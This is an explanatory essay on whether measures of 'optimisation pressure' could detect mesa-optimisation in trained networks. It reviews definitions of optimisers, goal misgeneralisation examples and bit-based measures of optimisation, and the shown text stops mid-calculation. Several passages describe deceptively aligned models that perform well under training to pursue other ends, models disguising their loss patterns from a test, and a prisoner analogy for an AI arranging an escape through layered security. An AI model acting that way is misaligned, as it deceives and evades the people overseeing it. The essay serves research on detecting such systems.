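# Optimisation pressure as a test for mesa-optimisation: can it be measured, and would it be valid?

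## What mesa-optimisation is and what a pressure measure would have to detect

Mesa-optimisation occurs when training a machine-learning model, itself an optimisation process, produces a model that runs its own optimisation process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and argued that mesa-optimisation is a safety problem because the second process may pursue a different objective from the one the developers trained for. Developers do not choose whether mesa-optimisation occurs, and they have no standard way to tell whether it has. One idea is to measure "optimisation pressure", meaning how much optimising went into a model or comes out of it, and infer from the result whether the model contains an optimiser. So far, only components of such a metric appear to exist.

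### Training and what it can produce

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss function, which scores how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and run gradient descent. This procedure calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, where the network chooses actions in an environment, training increases a reward instead of lowering a loss. In both cases the developers specify the score and the training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm that the trained network runs.

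That algorithm may consist of learned heuristics, which are rules that map situations to outputs without comparing alternatives. It may also include learned search, a computation that generates options and compares them while the model runs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that training might favour search because a network that has to handle a wide variety of inputs can do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for each situation. This could happen in reinforcement learning, but also in next-word prediction, the task on which developers first train language models.

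Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the score it optimises the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its mesa-objective. They use "mesa", as the opposite of "meta", for an optimiser one level below the base optimiser. The term applies to the network as a whole, not to a smaller agent inside it. Their example is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that plans by searching a tree of predicted future states. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, whereas a mesa-optimiser would have acquired something like it through training alone.

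The 2019 definition of "optimiser" is strict. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, over possible ways to close a bottle. The 2019 paper says image classifiers are generally like the cap, because they don't optimise anything themselves even though training has optimised them for low error.

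So whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. This makes it hard to measure from outside, since two models could give identical outputs on every test even if only one is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger defended this definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He argued that behaviour on the training data cannot distinguish a model that searches against an objective from one that gets the same results with a bundle of heuristics, yet the two may behave very differently on new inputs. He also wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimiser. That depends on gradient descent's inductive biases, its tendency to favour some solutions (simple ones, for instance) over others that score equally well, and those biases act on the network's internals. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that gradient descent selects mostly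 on behaviour and that researchers could say little about the internals, so a behavioural definition might be easier to reason about. Hubinger granted both points but kept the definition because behaviour does not settle the question he cared about.

A system's behavioural objective is whatever it appears to be optimising, or more formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) would recover. Every system trivially has a behavioural objective, but it has a mesa-objective only if it performs search. A bottle cap, for example, does no search, yet it perfectly optimises the behavioural objective of acting like a bottle cap.

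The paper's maze example shows how a learned objective can differ from the intended one. An agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places. The agent may head for the blue doors, or it may navigate just as competently to the red objects, a failure that Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. But a network that had learned the heuristic "steer towards red" would go wrong in the same way without doing any search, so this kind of failure is not by itself evidence of mesa-optimisation.

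### Why anyone would want a detector

One worry is that a network might come to run a powerful search that its developers did not intend. A search that optimises hard for its objective can select extreme actions well outside the intended scope, even if the mesa-objective matches the base objective perfectly, because the base objective may itself be a poor proxy for what people want. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might then be better to have no mesa-optimiser at all.

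The other worry is the gap between the two objectives, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the inner alignment problem. Training compares the objectives only on training data. The paper draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, yet humans pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children. It adds that the analogy probably won't survive close scrutiny. The most troubling version of the problem is deceptive alignment, in which a model has learned enough about the training process to score well on the base objective as a means to some other end. Ordinary testing is least informative about such a model, so a measure that did not depend on good behaviour under test would be most useful here.

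The research group EleutherAI says the long-term goal of its work on mesa-optimisation is to detect, before deployment, networks that might later turn against their users. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work at the research organisation FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso describes the study of how networks plan internally as "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". He thinks planning towards long-term goals is the most likely source of existential risk that involves no human intervention, though he does not think it makes up most of the total risk.

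*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) described its own work as speculative and said that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reported evidence of mesa-optimisation in Transformers, the type of network behind language models, after training on sequences from linear and nonlinear dynamical systems. Simple probes could read the next value from the network's internal activations, and were more accurate at deeper layers and with more context. This is consistent with a network that gradually optimises an internal prediction model. The finding makes the question of detection less hypothetical, though fitting a predictor is very different from planning a route to a red object, and the probe results are weaker evidence than a traced algorithm would be.

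### Two things called optimisation pressure

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimization pressure" to mean something that training does to a model. For instance, they discuss a deceptive model that infers the pressure may one day disappear. A clearer name is "training pressure", meaning how much selection the base optimiser has applied to the model.

The same paper notes that optimisation power can be applied at two levels. The base optimiser can use it to select a finely tuned network, or the network can use it to select finely tuned actions. The second of these is exerted optimisation, which is how much the trained model steers outcomes towards some target.

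People easily confuse pre-theoretic concepts such as "optimization pressure" with the actual process of gradient updates. A forum commenter with the username mesaoptimizer warns against this mistake and admits to having made it dozens of times. The same comment rejects the term "mesaoptimizer" as a way of thinking about alignment.

The two readings lead to different detection claims. If pressure means training pressure, the claim is that a model contains learned search if it has undergone more than a certain amount of selection. If pressure means exerted optimisation, the claim is that a model must be running a search if it moves outcomes more than a certain distance from where they would otherwise have been.

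The bottle cap is a problem for both claims. Its designer may have selected heavily, working through thousands of shapes, yet the cap does not search. It would also score well on exerted optimisation, because it keeps in water that would spill from an open bottle lying on its side. Noughts and crosses is a similar case within machine learning. Simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a base optimiser may never produce a system that searches, however long it runs. Both claims therefore need a further premise about when heuristics stop being good enough. The 2019 paper offers one, based on how varied the training environment is.

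### Bits and divergence

We can measure both quantities in bits. Each bit of optimisation is one halving of the set of possibilities that would do at least as well as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post that reviews proposed measures, illustrates this with eight possible outcomes ranked from best to worst. If a system achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good as what happened. That is a quarter of the outcomes, or two halvings, so the system gets 2 bits. It would get 3 bits for the best outcome and none for the worst.

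Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so a probability usually replaces the count. This requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation took place. Two bits then means that the chance of doing this well by default was one in four.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the same unit to training, where they count how many times the optimiser halves the space of possible policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). When the unit is used to measure the trained model's effect on the world, the set being halved contains outcomes instead. A network that took a thousand bits of selection to find therefore does not necessarily steer outcomes by a thousand bits.

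The other tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Imagine a maze with a left exit and a right exit, where by default an agent leaves by each half the time, and suppose that after training it leaves by the left 90% of the time. For each exit, take the new probability times the base-2 logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and add the results:

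0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

An agent that still split evenly would score 0, and one that always went left would score 1. A reported KL divergence has to include its direction, because the same change comes to about 0.74 bits when measured from the default to the trained distribution.

KL divergence also doesn't measure success. An agent that went right 90% of the time would get the same 0.53 bits whichever exit was better. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up post from August 2023, therefore treats the divergence as "disturbance", a goal-neutral measure of how much an action affects the world. It also discusses crediting an action only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good.

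The shared unit does not imply a shared theory. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes Claude Shannon as its model because he took the vague word "information" and put it on one consistent scale across many contexts. The post asks whether the same could be done for optimisation. It finds no satisfactory measure that takes into account how much better one outcome is than another, and ends with "The search continues." The follow-up presents what it calls negative evidence that the analogy with Shannon is fertile.

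### What a working detector needs

A detector built on either reading of pressure needs four things:

- a defined target, meaning a statement of what counts as learned search that is precise enough for two people examining the same network to agree
- a number that someone can actually compute for a real network, with the default distribution or the space of policies written down
- a reason to think that the number goes up when the target is present and stays low when it is absent
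- a validation on reference systems, models whose internal algorithm researchers know independently of the number

The last of these is easy to skip, but if a high score is the only evidence that a model contains search, there is no way to show that the score is wrong.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) comes closest to a named proposal. It describes an ideal "agentic" function that combines curiosity (seeking out situations one predicts badly) with empowerment (keeping many options open, each with a predictable result). The closer a system is to this ideal, the more it counts as a mesa-optimiser. To measure the distance, Kapelko takes the reward functions for which the system's behaviour and the ideal function's behaviour would be optimal, standardises them to remove differences that don't affect behaviour, and measures the gap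 between them.

This metric provides the required number, at least in theory, but it measures resemblance to one particular ideal rather than pressure in either sense. A maze agent that plans its way to red objects would be a mesa-optimiser under the 2019 definition, even though its objective could be very far from curiosity and empowerment. The distance also compares rewards by the behaviour they induce, so it cannot distinguish search from heuristics that produce the same behaviour. The case for the metric is theoretical, and Kapelko concedes that the underlying definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

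*Three questions about mesa optimizers*, a forum post, asks whether inputs and outputs alone could reveal a mesa-optimiser. It suggests comparing a network's loss on easy inputs with its loss on inputs hard enough to require optimisation. A network that has learned search should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on heuristics should do worse on the hard ones.

A reply to the post proposes looking at the whole distribution of losses. If a network generates several candidates and keeps the best, its losses should be distributed like the minimum of several draws. The reply also lists ways this test could fail. If the losses were exponentially distributed before selection, their minimum would be too, so the distribution's shape would not reveal the selection. A network that selects by a mesa-objective unrelated to the loss is not minimising the loss, so it need not show the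 pattern. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could also make its losses look ordinary. Neither this idea nor the easy-and-hard comparison has been tested, and the post's author says they do not know how feasible the comparison is.

So the idea exists only in pieces: a unit, some behavioural hunches, an argument about training, and a distance to an ideal agent. Of the four requirements, the target has been in doubt the longest. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to evaluate whether a model is a mesa-optimiser, partly because researchers could see little of what goes on inside neural networks and partly because there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser. They also said that formal verification, which uses algorithms to prove that a network has some property, could not easily check for optimisation because nobody had formally specified it. Two years later,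 on AXRP, Hubinger still called the concept "notoriously difficult to define".

Real networks may also not divide cleanly into optimisers and non-optimisers. *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that they will contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities mixed in, and compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster probably searches very little and relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit search in slower games. Under the 2019 definition, this player is not an optimiser, but a pressure measure could easily give them a very high score.

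## Choosing what counts as an optimiser

A detector needs a definition of "optimiser", and there are several competing ones. They match on the easy cases but differ on many of the systems people would want to test, so the same result on the same network can be right under one definition and wrong under another. The strictest, from Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, requires internal search against an explicit objective. The others are based on where a system ends up, how well it steers, or when it works out an answer.

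### Convergence from many starting points

Alex Flint defines optimisation by what a whole physical system does over time. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak example of an optimising system. It still reaches the bottom if someone nudges it halfway down. Billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge changes where they come to rest.

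Flint's example from computing is a program that finds √2 by running gradient descent on (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If the first guess is 1, the slope there is −4, so a step size of 0.1 makes the next guess 1.4. The one after is about 1.42, and after some overshooting the program settles at 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.1 partway through, the later steps still bring it to 1.414, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong answer if its data were changed while it was running.

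This definition does not determine whether a network, considered alone, is an optimiser. Flint points out that a growing tree is an optimising system even though it cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, and concludes that "is X an optimiser?" will not always have an answer. With a maze agent, the system that converges includes both the agent and the maze. A detector based on this definition would score the two together, and its builder would need a further argument for attributing the optimisation to the network.

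Flint also treats optimisation as a matter of degree. One dimension is robustness, the variety and size of the disturbances the system can absorb. Another is retargetability, whether a tiny change to the system would make it converge just as reliably on a different target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot could send it to a different destination, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Retargetability is probably the more useful of the two for finding mesa-optimisers, since a system that is easy to retarget probably stores its target somewhere.

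One problem with the definition is that the size of the basin depends on how the analyst describes the system. Adding a thousand irrelevant variables that always reset to zero enlarges the basin enormously but leaves the target set unchanged. A program that finds a minimum in one step of algebra also fits the definition poorly, because it plainly solves an optimisation problem but follows no path that anyone could disturb. Even so, others share the broad approach. *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a forum post, treats an internally represented preference as a useful special case of optimisation, not as part of its definition.

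### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski responded to the work on mesa-optimisation by dividing optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. A standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores candidate solutions. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has sensors and actuators and gets only one path through the world, so it cannot try an option and then start again. Each decision it makes affects which decisions are available later.

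The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski thought this choice "isn't obviously right". A plant has no explicit target and runs no search that anyone knows of, but it achieves complicated things in complicated environments. A guided missile may even have a simple model of the world and an explicit target, but still steer by formula.

The distinction affects measurement. For a selection process, an analyst can inspect the options and the scoring rule, and so can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. For a control process, the analyst has to supply the paths the system did not take, a default distribution, and often the objective. *Selection vs Control* calls the first situation fairly objective and the second very subjective.

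A system can also be both a selector and a controller. A chess program is a controller in the game, where it cannot take moves back, and it contains a selection process that compares thousands of possible moves. Such a system can score high on selection and low on control. For example, a maze agent with an outdated map might pick the best of a thousand imagined routes and walk into a new wall. It would select strongly among the routes it imagined but control badly, judging by where it ended up. A test for learned search that measured only outcomes would miss it.

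In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimisation algorithm such as a planner. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, which includes mesa-searchers but also thermostat-like rules and memorised interventions. Demski doubts that "search" has a clear boundary, and describes a continuum:

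- brute-force search through a large space of strategies
- search that uses heuristics to skip unpromising options
- methods such as binary search, which exploit the structure of a problem but still iterate
- calculus, which can find a solution directly with no iteration
- decision trees
- lookup tables

The post proposes including all of them. It acknowledges Richard Ngo's objection that this would include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as a model that answers each question well without steering the world in any consistent direction, but the post does not settle how to define total myopia. Until someone defines it, mesa-control is a poor target for a new detector, because ordinary performance tests already measure competence.

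### Work done now or in advance

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser computes a new answer for each situation, for example by searching a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser applies a mapping from situations to answers that it has already learned. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but applying it takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. In chess, a direct optimiser needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, while an amortised one would have to train on millions of games.

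Direct and amortised optimisers should also behave differently in new situations. Given more time, a direct optimiser can search further and do something unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its mapping generalises, so its behaviour is more likely to stay close to what it learned. This is a reason to find out which kind a system is, as well as how well it performs.

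In these terms, mesa-optimisation happens when training that should produce an amortised mapping produces a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge thinks, but is not certain, that current architectures make powerful versions of this difficult, because search takes repeated steps and a network has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass (one run from input to output). A search could also form across several passes, because each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input and can carry intermediate results forward. Anyone testing a language model therefore has to specify whether the system under test is one pass or the whole sequence of passes.

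### Harm without search

The case against making search the target comes mainly from Matthew Barnett. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a hypothetical network that learned to collect keys in a maze because keys helped it earn reward in training. The network follows the wall until a key comes into view and then moves towards the key, so it can go wrong without searching, like an agent that simply steers towards red. The post suggests worrying instead about "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one thing competently does another, with worse results than if it had simply failed.

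Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, gives the example of a simulated lunar lander trained only with red landing pads. The lander learns a few rules: if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if it is to the right, swap those settings; if it is directly below, run both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, the lander will guide itself skilfully into the crater without ever comparing two courses of action.

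Hubinger replied that he accepted such examples in simple environments, but thought a system would still need optimisation for its capabilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. He added that he was quite uncertain. Barnett had anticipated this objection in his post by describing a more capable agent that uses the same kind of if-then rules to call complicated subroutines. Some of those subroutines may run powerful searches, but the fault lies in the rules that decide which one to call. Hubinger considered this ordinary optimisation with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett answered that one could also describe a calculator as maximising the probability of giving the outputs it gives, and learn nothing about how it works.

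The dispute is partly about words, but anyone building a detector has to take it into account. A tool that finds a search and identifies its objective could correctly report that the route-planning subroutine searches for short routes. That would be reassuring, but the tool could still miss the rule that sends the agent to the wrong city.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example from a trained agent, which learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an "expert" that already does so. When the researchers replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always uses a wrong order, the agent follows it despite receiving negative rewards. When they instead flip the agent's view upside down, it loses ability and gets stuck near the top of the map. Following a partner does not obviously require search, so the experiment supports Barnett's claim that a simple rule can produce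 competent pursuit of the wrong thing. It is not evidence for or against Hubinger's claim about systems capable of serious harm.

In a reply to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one of the 2019 paper's authors agreed that talk of mesa-optimisation is too specific for the practical worry, and that the paper could have taken a broader view. But the author also argued that talking only about bad generalisation would give up too much, since solutions will probably need some theory of how agents work internally.

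### Six cases

The table applies each account to the same systems. The last column covers a kind of failure that concerns Barnett, not a definition of an optimiser. Only some of the verdicts come from the people who proposed the accounts; the rest are based on the accounts' wording.

| Case | Internal search | Robust convergence | Control | Direct optimisation | Could competently pursue a wrong target |
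|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stored table of maze solutions | No | Depends on what it stores | Yes, in stored mazes | No | Yes, in stored mazes |
| Network that runs a planning algorithm | Yes | Yes, if it replans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess network that picks moves in one pass | Unknown from outside | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | No, unless it has learned to search | Yes |
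| Language model that tries and discards plans in writing | Yes for the whole loop, unknown for one pass | Depends on the task | Yes, if it steers towards something | Yes, in a basic form | Yes |

The bottle cap is the easiest case to classify. It has no sensors or actuators, and it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't return spilled water, so its basin is no larger than its target set and Flint's definition excludes it. The planner is almost as easy. It qualifies as a direct optimiser and a mesa-searcher, and it also converges robustly if it replans when someone moves it. A detector that separated caps from planners would therefore look correct under nearly any definition, so these two cases are a weak test.

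The thermostat shows that a system can steer without searching. If someone opens a window, the thermostat returns the room to the set temperature, which is enough for Flint's definition and for control. It may store its target explicitly, but it compares no options, so it fails the 2019 definition. It also applies a fixed rule instead of working out a fresh answer. A thermostat in direct sunlight will reliably keep a room too cold, so steering towards a wrong target doesn't require search either.

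Whether the maze table counts as an optimiser can depend on how it stores moves. If it holds one list of moves for each maze, a single push off course ruins the rest of the route, and the system does not converge. If it holds a move for every position in every maze, the agent can look up its new position after a push and continue to the exit. Neither version searches when it runs, but the second might look just like a planner in every maze it has stored.

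The chess network is the most important case to classify and the hardest. It is amortised by design, since it maps a board to a move without any built-in tree search. But training may have produced something inside it that compares future positions, and only examining the network can show whether it has. Flint's definition raises a different complication, because it treats the opponent as part of the system. The same network, running the same internal algorithm, converges on winning positions against a beginner and on losing positions against a much stronger program.

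For the language model, the disagreement is about whether the system is a single pass or the whole loop of repeated passes. Each pass might only predict a plausible next word, while the loop proposes plans, criticises them and keeps one. Millidge describes this kind of written reasoning as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimisation. The loop would also meet the 2019 definition if the writing states a criterion and the comparison determines the answer. But if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote out the alternatives, the text would look like a search even though the comparison in it did not select the answer.

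### Systems that search some of the time

Most capable systems are likely to mix direct and amortised optimisation, like the chess grandmaster with one second per move. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which learned estimates of good moves and positions guide an explicit tree search. People also switch between the two. They act on habit when a situation is familiar or they are under mental load, and they plan when a task is new and important. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by another writer, treats the two as ends of a spectrum for this reason.

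A single position on a spectrum may still be too simple. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argues that a system need not act on expected consequences to the same degree in everything it does. It could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* similarly argues that a person may plan a trip from London to Edinburgh without having an objective that governs their whole life. The post considers saying that a model like this contains several mesa-optimisers instead of being one, but raises the concern that this would suggest parts constantly competing for influence.

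A system that searches only occasionally can pose a similar risk to one that searches constantly. A reply to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* illustrates this with three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends one hour working on his escape. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail at once is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Bob, like Alice, can arrange for all five to fail together, so the risk he poses is similar to hers.

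Averaging over inputs would make a network like Bob hard to detect. Suppose a measure gives 10 bits when a network searches and 0 when it does not. A network that searches on one input in a thousand would average 0.01 bits, which could easily be dismissed as noise. A yes-or-no label for the whole network would instead exaggerate rare search, because it would put this network in the same class as one that searches on every input.

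The better target is the network's computation on a single input, which counts as search if the network generates options, evaluates them and uses the result to choose. Researchers can then report how often search occurs, on which inputs, and how much it changes what the network does. Those are matters of degree, but they describe something identifiable. Testing can still miss search, because finding none on a million inputs does not rule it out on the next one, particularly if it occurs only in situations that the tests leave out.

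"Could be described as search" is too weak a criterion even for a single computation. A reply to *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* observes that any mapping from inputs to outputs can be rewritten as the minimisation of some internal energy function. For example, if whatever the network outputs has an energy of 0 and everything else has an energy of 1, every network is a perfect minimiser. A computation counts as search only if the options and their evaluations are separate steps in it, and changing an evaluation can change the choice.

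### A narrow target or a broad one

The main advantage of the narrow definition is that researchers can check, at least in principle, whether a network meets it. They can look inside the network for options, evaluations and a choice, and a claim to have found them can be wrong in specific ways. Another reason to use the definition, which Hubinger gave on AXRP, is that a model searching a large space selects very strongly by its criterion, so it matters very much what that criterion is. If the most dangerous models turn out to search, researchers might also be able to separate the objective from the rest of the network and inspect it.

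The argument for a broad definition is that, as *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* puts it, a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, whatever algorithm they run. Evidence against one also need not be evidence against the other. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computation and memory that a network could have used for a better policy, so training with a fixed computing budget may not favour it. But the post says that gradient descent might still select for control. A developer who accepts this argument and expects no mesa-searchers could therefore still end up with a network that steers effectively towards the wrong outcome.

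Another reply to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* suggests a middle option, which is to worry mainly about systems that it makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal different from the training objective, whether or not they search. This is probably the best description of the danger, but it is hard to build a detector for, because people can disagree about which goal a system's behaviour expresses, or whether it expresses one at all.

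The narrow target seems the right choice for a detector of mesa-optimisation: learned search, assessed one computation at a time, with the boundary of the system written down beforehand. Broad definitions cover more of what could go wrong, but developers would learn nothing from a detector that covers every competent policy that they couldn't learn from a performance test. With the narrow target, however, a negative result is little evidence of safety, since the red-seeking lander, for example, would pass and still fly into the crater.

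## Expressing optimisation in bits

Learned search is a kind of computation, but the best-developed mathematics of optimisation measures results, by how unlikely they would have been if nothing had been steering towards them. The basic formula comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Most later proposals are attempts to repair it or objections to it.

### Yudkowsky's measure

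The formula needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution over them. Add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and take the negative logarithm:

optimisation in bits = −log₂(default probability of doing at least as well)

For the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, this gives −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits, as before. A result that a random draw would match or beat once in a million tries corresponds to 19.9 bits.

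Ties in the ranking lower the score. Alex Altair's *Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of three fair coins ranked by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight sequences contain at least two heads. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their bits, weighted by how likely each outcome is given that action.

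A system that does no optimising still scores above zero on average, because only the worst outcome scores 0. Drawing at random from eight equally likely outcomes, for example, gives an average of 1.09 bits. Altair notes that the default amount is, in a sense, one bit, and prefers to measure the difference between two states, such as the start and end of a run. A detector that used the raw formula would have to allow for this baseline.

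Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if there were no optimisers, so on his reading a high score is strong evidence for one. A commenter on his post objected that this resembles the usual misreading of p-values. Suppose any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits has a default probability of only 1 in 1,024, yet it is evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done much better. A detector therefore also needs estimates of how networks would score with and without learned search. The second estimate can't simply assume chance performance, because networks without learned search usually have good heuristics.

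The score also reveals little about the algorithm. A commenter on the forum post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two tasks. One is to find the number that gives a required total when added to another, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to find true-or-false values that give a logical formula a required value, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and programs that solve them then get the same number of bits.

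The formula also leaves out how many options the system tried and how long it took. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power, which is visible in results whatever the search process, from effort, which depends on the searcher and which, the commenter says, people sometimes call "pressure". Bits of outcome measure power, so calling them optimisation pressure could suggest that they measure how hard a network worked.

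### Ranking without values

A ranking shows which outcomes are better, but not by how much. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities (numbers for how good they are) of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always achieves the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/3. A second system has an even chance of the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, and the best, which scores 1.58, so it averages 0.79 bits. The second system gets the higher score even though its expected utility is 2, which is below the default average of 2.33, while the first system's is 3.

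Small errors in the utilities can also change the score a lot. Achieving the best outcome scores 1.58 bits if the middle outcome is worth 3.99, but 0.58 bits if it is worth exactly 4, because the two outcomes are then tied.

The obvious fix is to include the utilities, but they have no natural scale or zero point. Multiplying them all by 10 or adding 100 to each leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so it shouldn't change the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that weights each outcome by how far its utility is above the worst. In the example, the best outcome then scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome that is worth −1,000 but cannot happen shouldn't affect this score, yet it raises it to 1.58 bits. The post says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but its formula moves the score back towards Yudkowsky's.

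The post also examines an approach by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into a probability distribution so that maximising utility is equivalent to minimising the bits needed to describe the outcome. These bits are effectively units of utility, so multiplying all the utilities by 10 also multiplies the difference in bits between any two actions by 10.

Some people think a measure of optimisation should ignore utilities. One commenter imagines wanting to maximise income and choosing between a menial job and robbing someone at gunpoint. The job pays more, but that is no reason to think getting away with the robbery takes less optimisation. Altair also prefers rankings to utilities, arguing that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but that gradient descent and natural selection can move things up a ranking without them.

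*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that a ranking alone is not enough to compare agents when outcomes are uncertain. For instance, it doesn't determine whether the certain middle outcome is better than the gamble. Bits provide numbers for the comparison, but maximising expected bits is a form of reward maximisation, which ranking was supposed to avoid. The analyst also has to decide when to measure, because a system may accept worse states for a while to reach better ones later.

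For detecting learned search, the difficulty of finding a plan is probably more relevant than the plan's value, since a search that finds a rare but barely better plan is still a search. Value matters more for judging danger. *How to measure optimisation power* says there is no need to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

### Six conditions and an impossibility result

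The August 2023 follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sets out formally what a utility-based measure should satisfy. The measure takes three inputs (the default distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and the utility function) and returns a number. There are six formal conditions:

- Small changes to the inputs produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
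- Adding the same constant to all the utilities does not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If a fair or biased coin decides between two actions, the score for the whole arrangement is the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

Informally, the measure should also be "interesting and not weird", and lead to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utility directly. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't change when utility is rescaled or a constant is added to it, and it averages correctly over coin flips. It fails the other three formal conditions: it jumps when outcomes tie, it gives a positive score for doing nothing, and it can give a higher score to the action with lower expected utility.

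Each condition looks reasonable, but together they leave very little room. The coin-flip condition means that the score has to be an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. Because higher expected utility must mean a higher score, these averages have to put every possible gamble in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers can do this only if they differ in nothing but scale and zero point. So the numbers attached to the outcomes are just the utilities, rescaled, and the condition about unchanged expected utility puts the zero at the default average:

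score = (expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / scale

The scale can depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on the action. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, suppose the scale is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The certain middle outcome then scores (3 − 2.33) / 4 = 0.17, and the gamble scores (2 − 2.33) / 4 = −0.08. These scores have the right order and signs, but they aren't in bits and add no information beyond the expected utilities.

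The authors call the result "moderately strong evidence" that a measure meeting all six conditions can't also be interesting. A scale that depended on the default distribution and the utilities in some subtler way might still be informative, and one of the conditions could also be dropped. They also suggest that the project might be misguided, because the right concept may be utility itself or something unrelated to it.

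### Garrabrant's alternative

Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the coin-flip condition. An action's score is the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve at least the same expected utility as the action, measured as the KL divergence from the default distribution to the altered one. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

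In the three-outcome example, the certain middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change that achieves this is to reduce the probability of the worst outcome from 1/3 to 1/6, raise the best from 1/3 to 1/2, and leave the middle one at 1/3. The divergence is:

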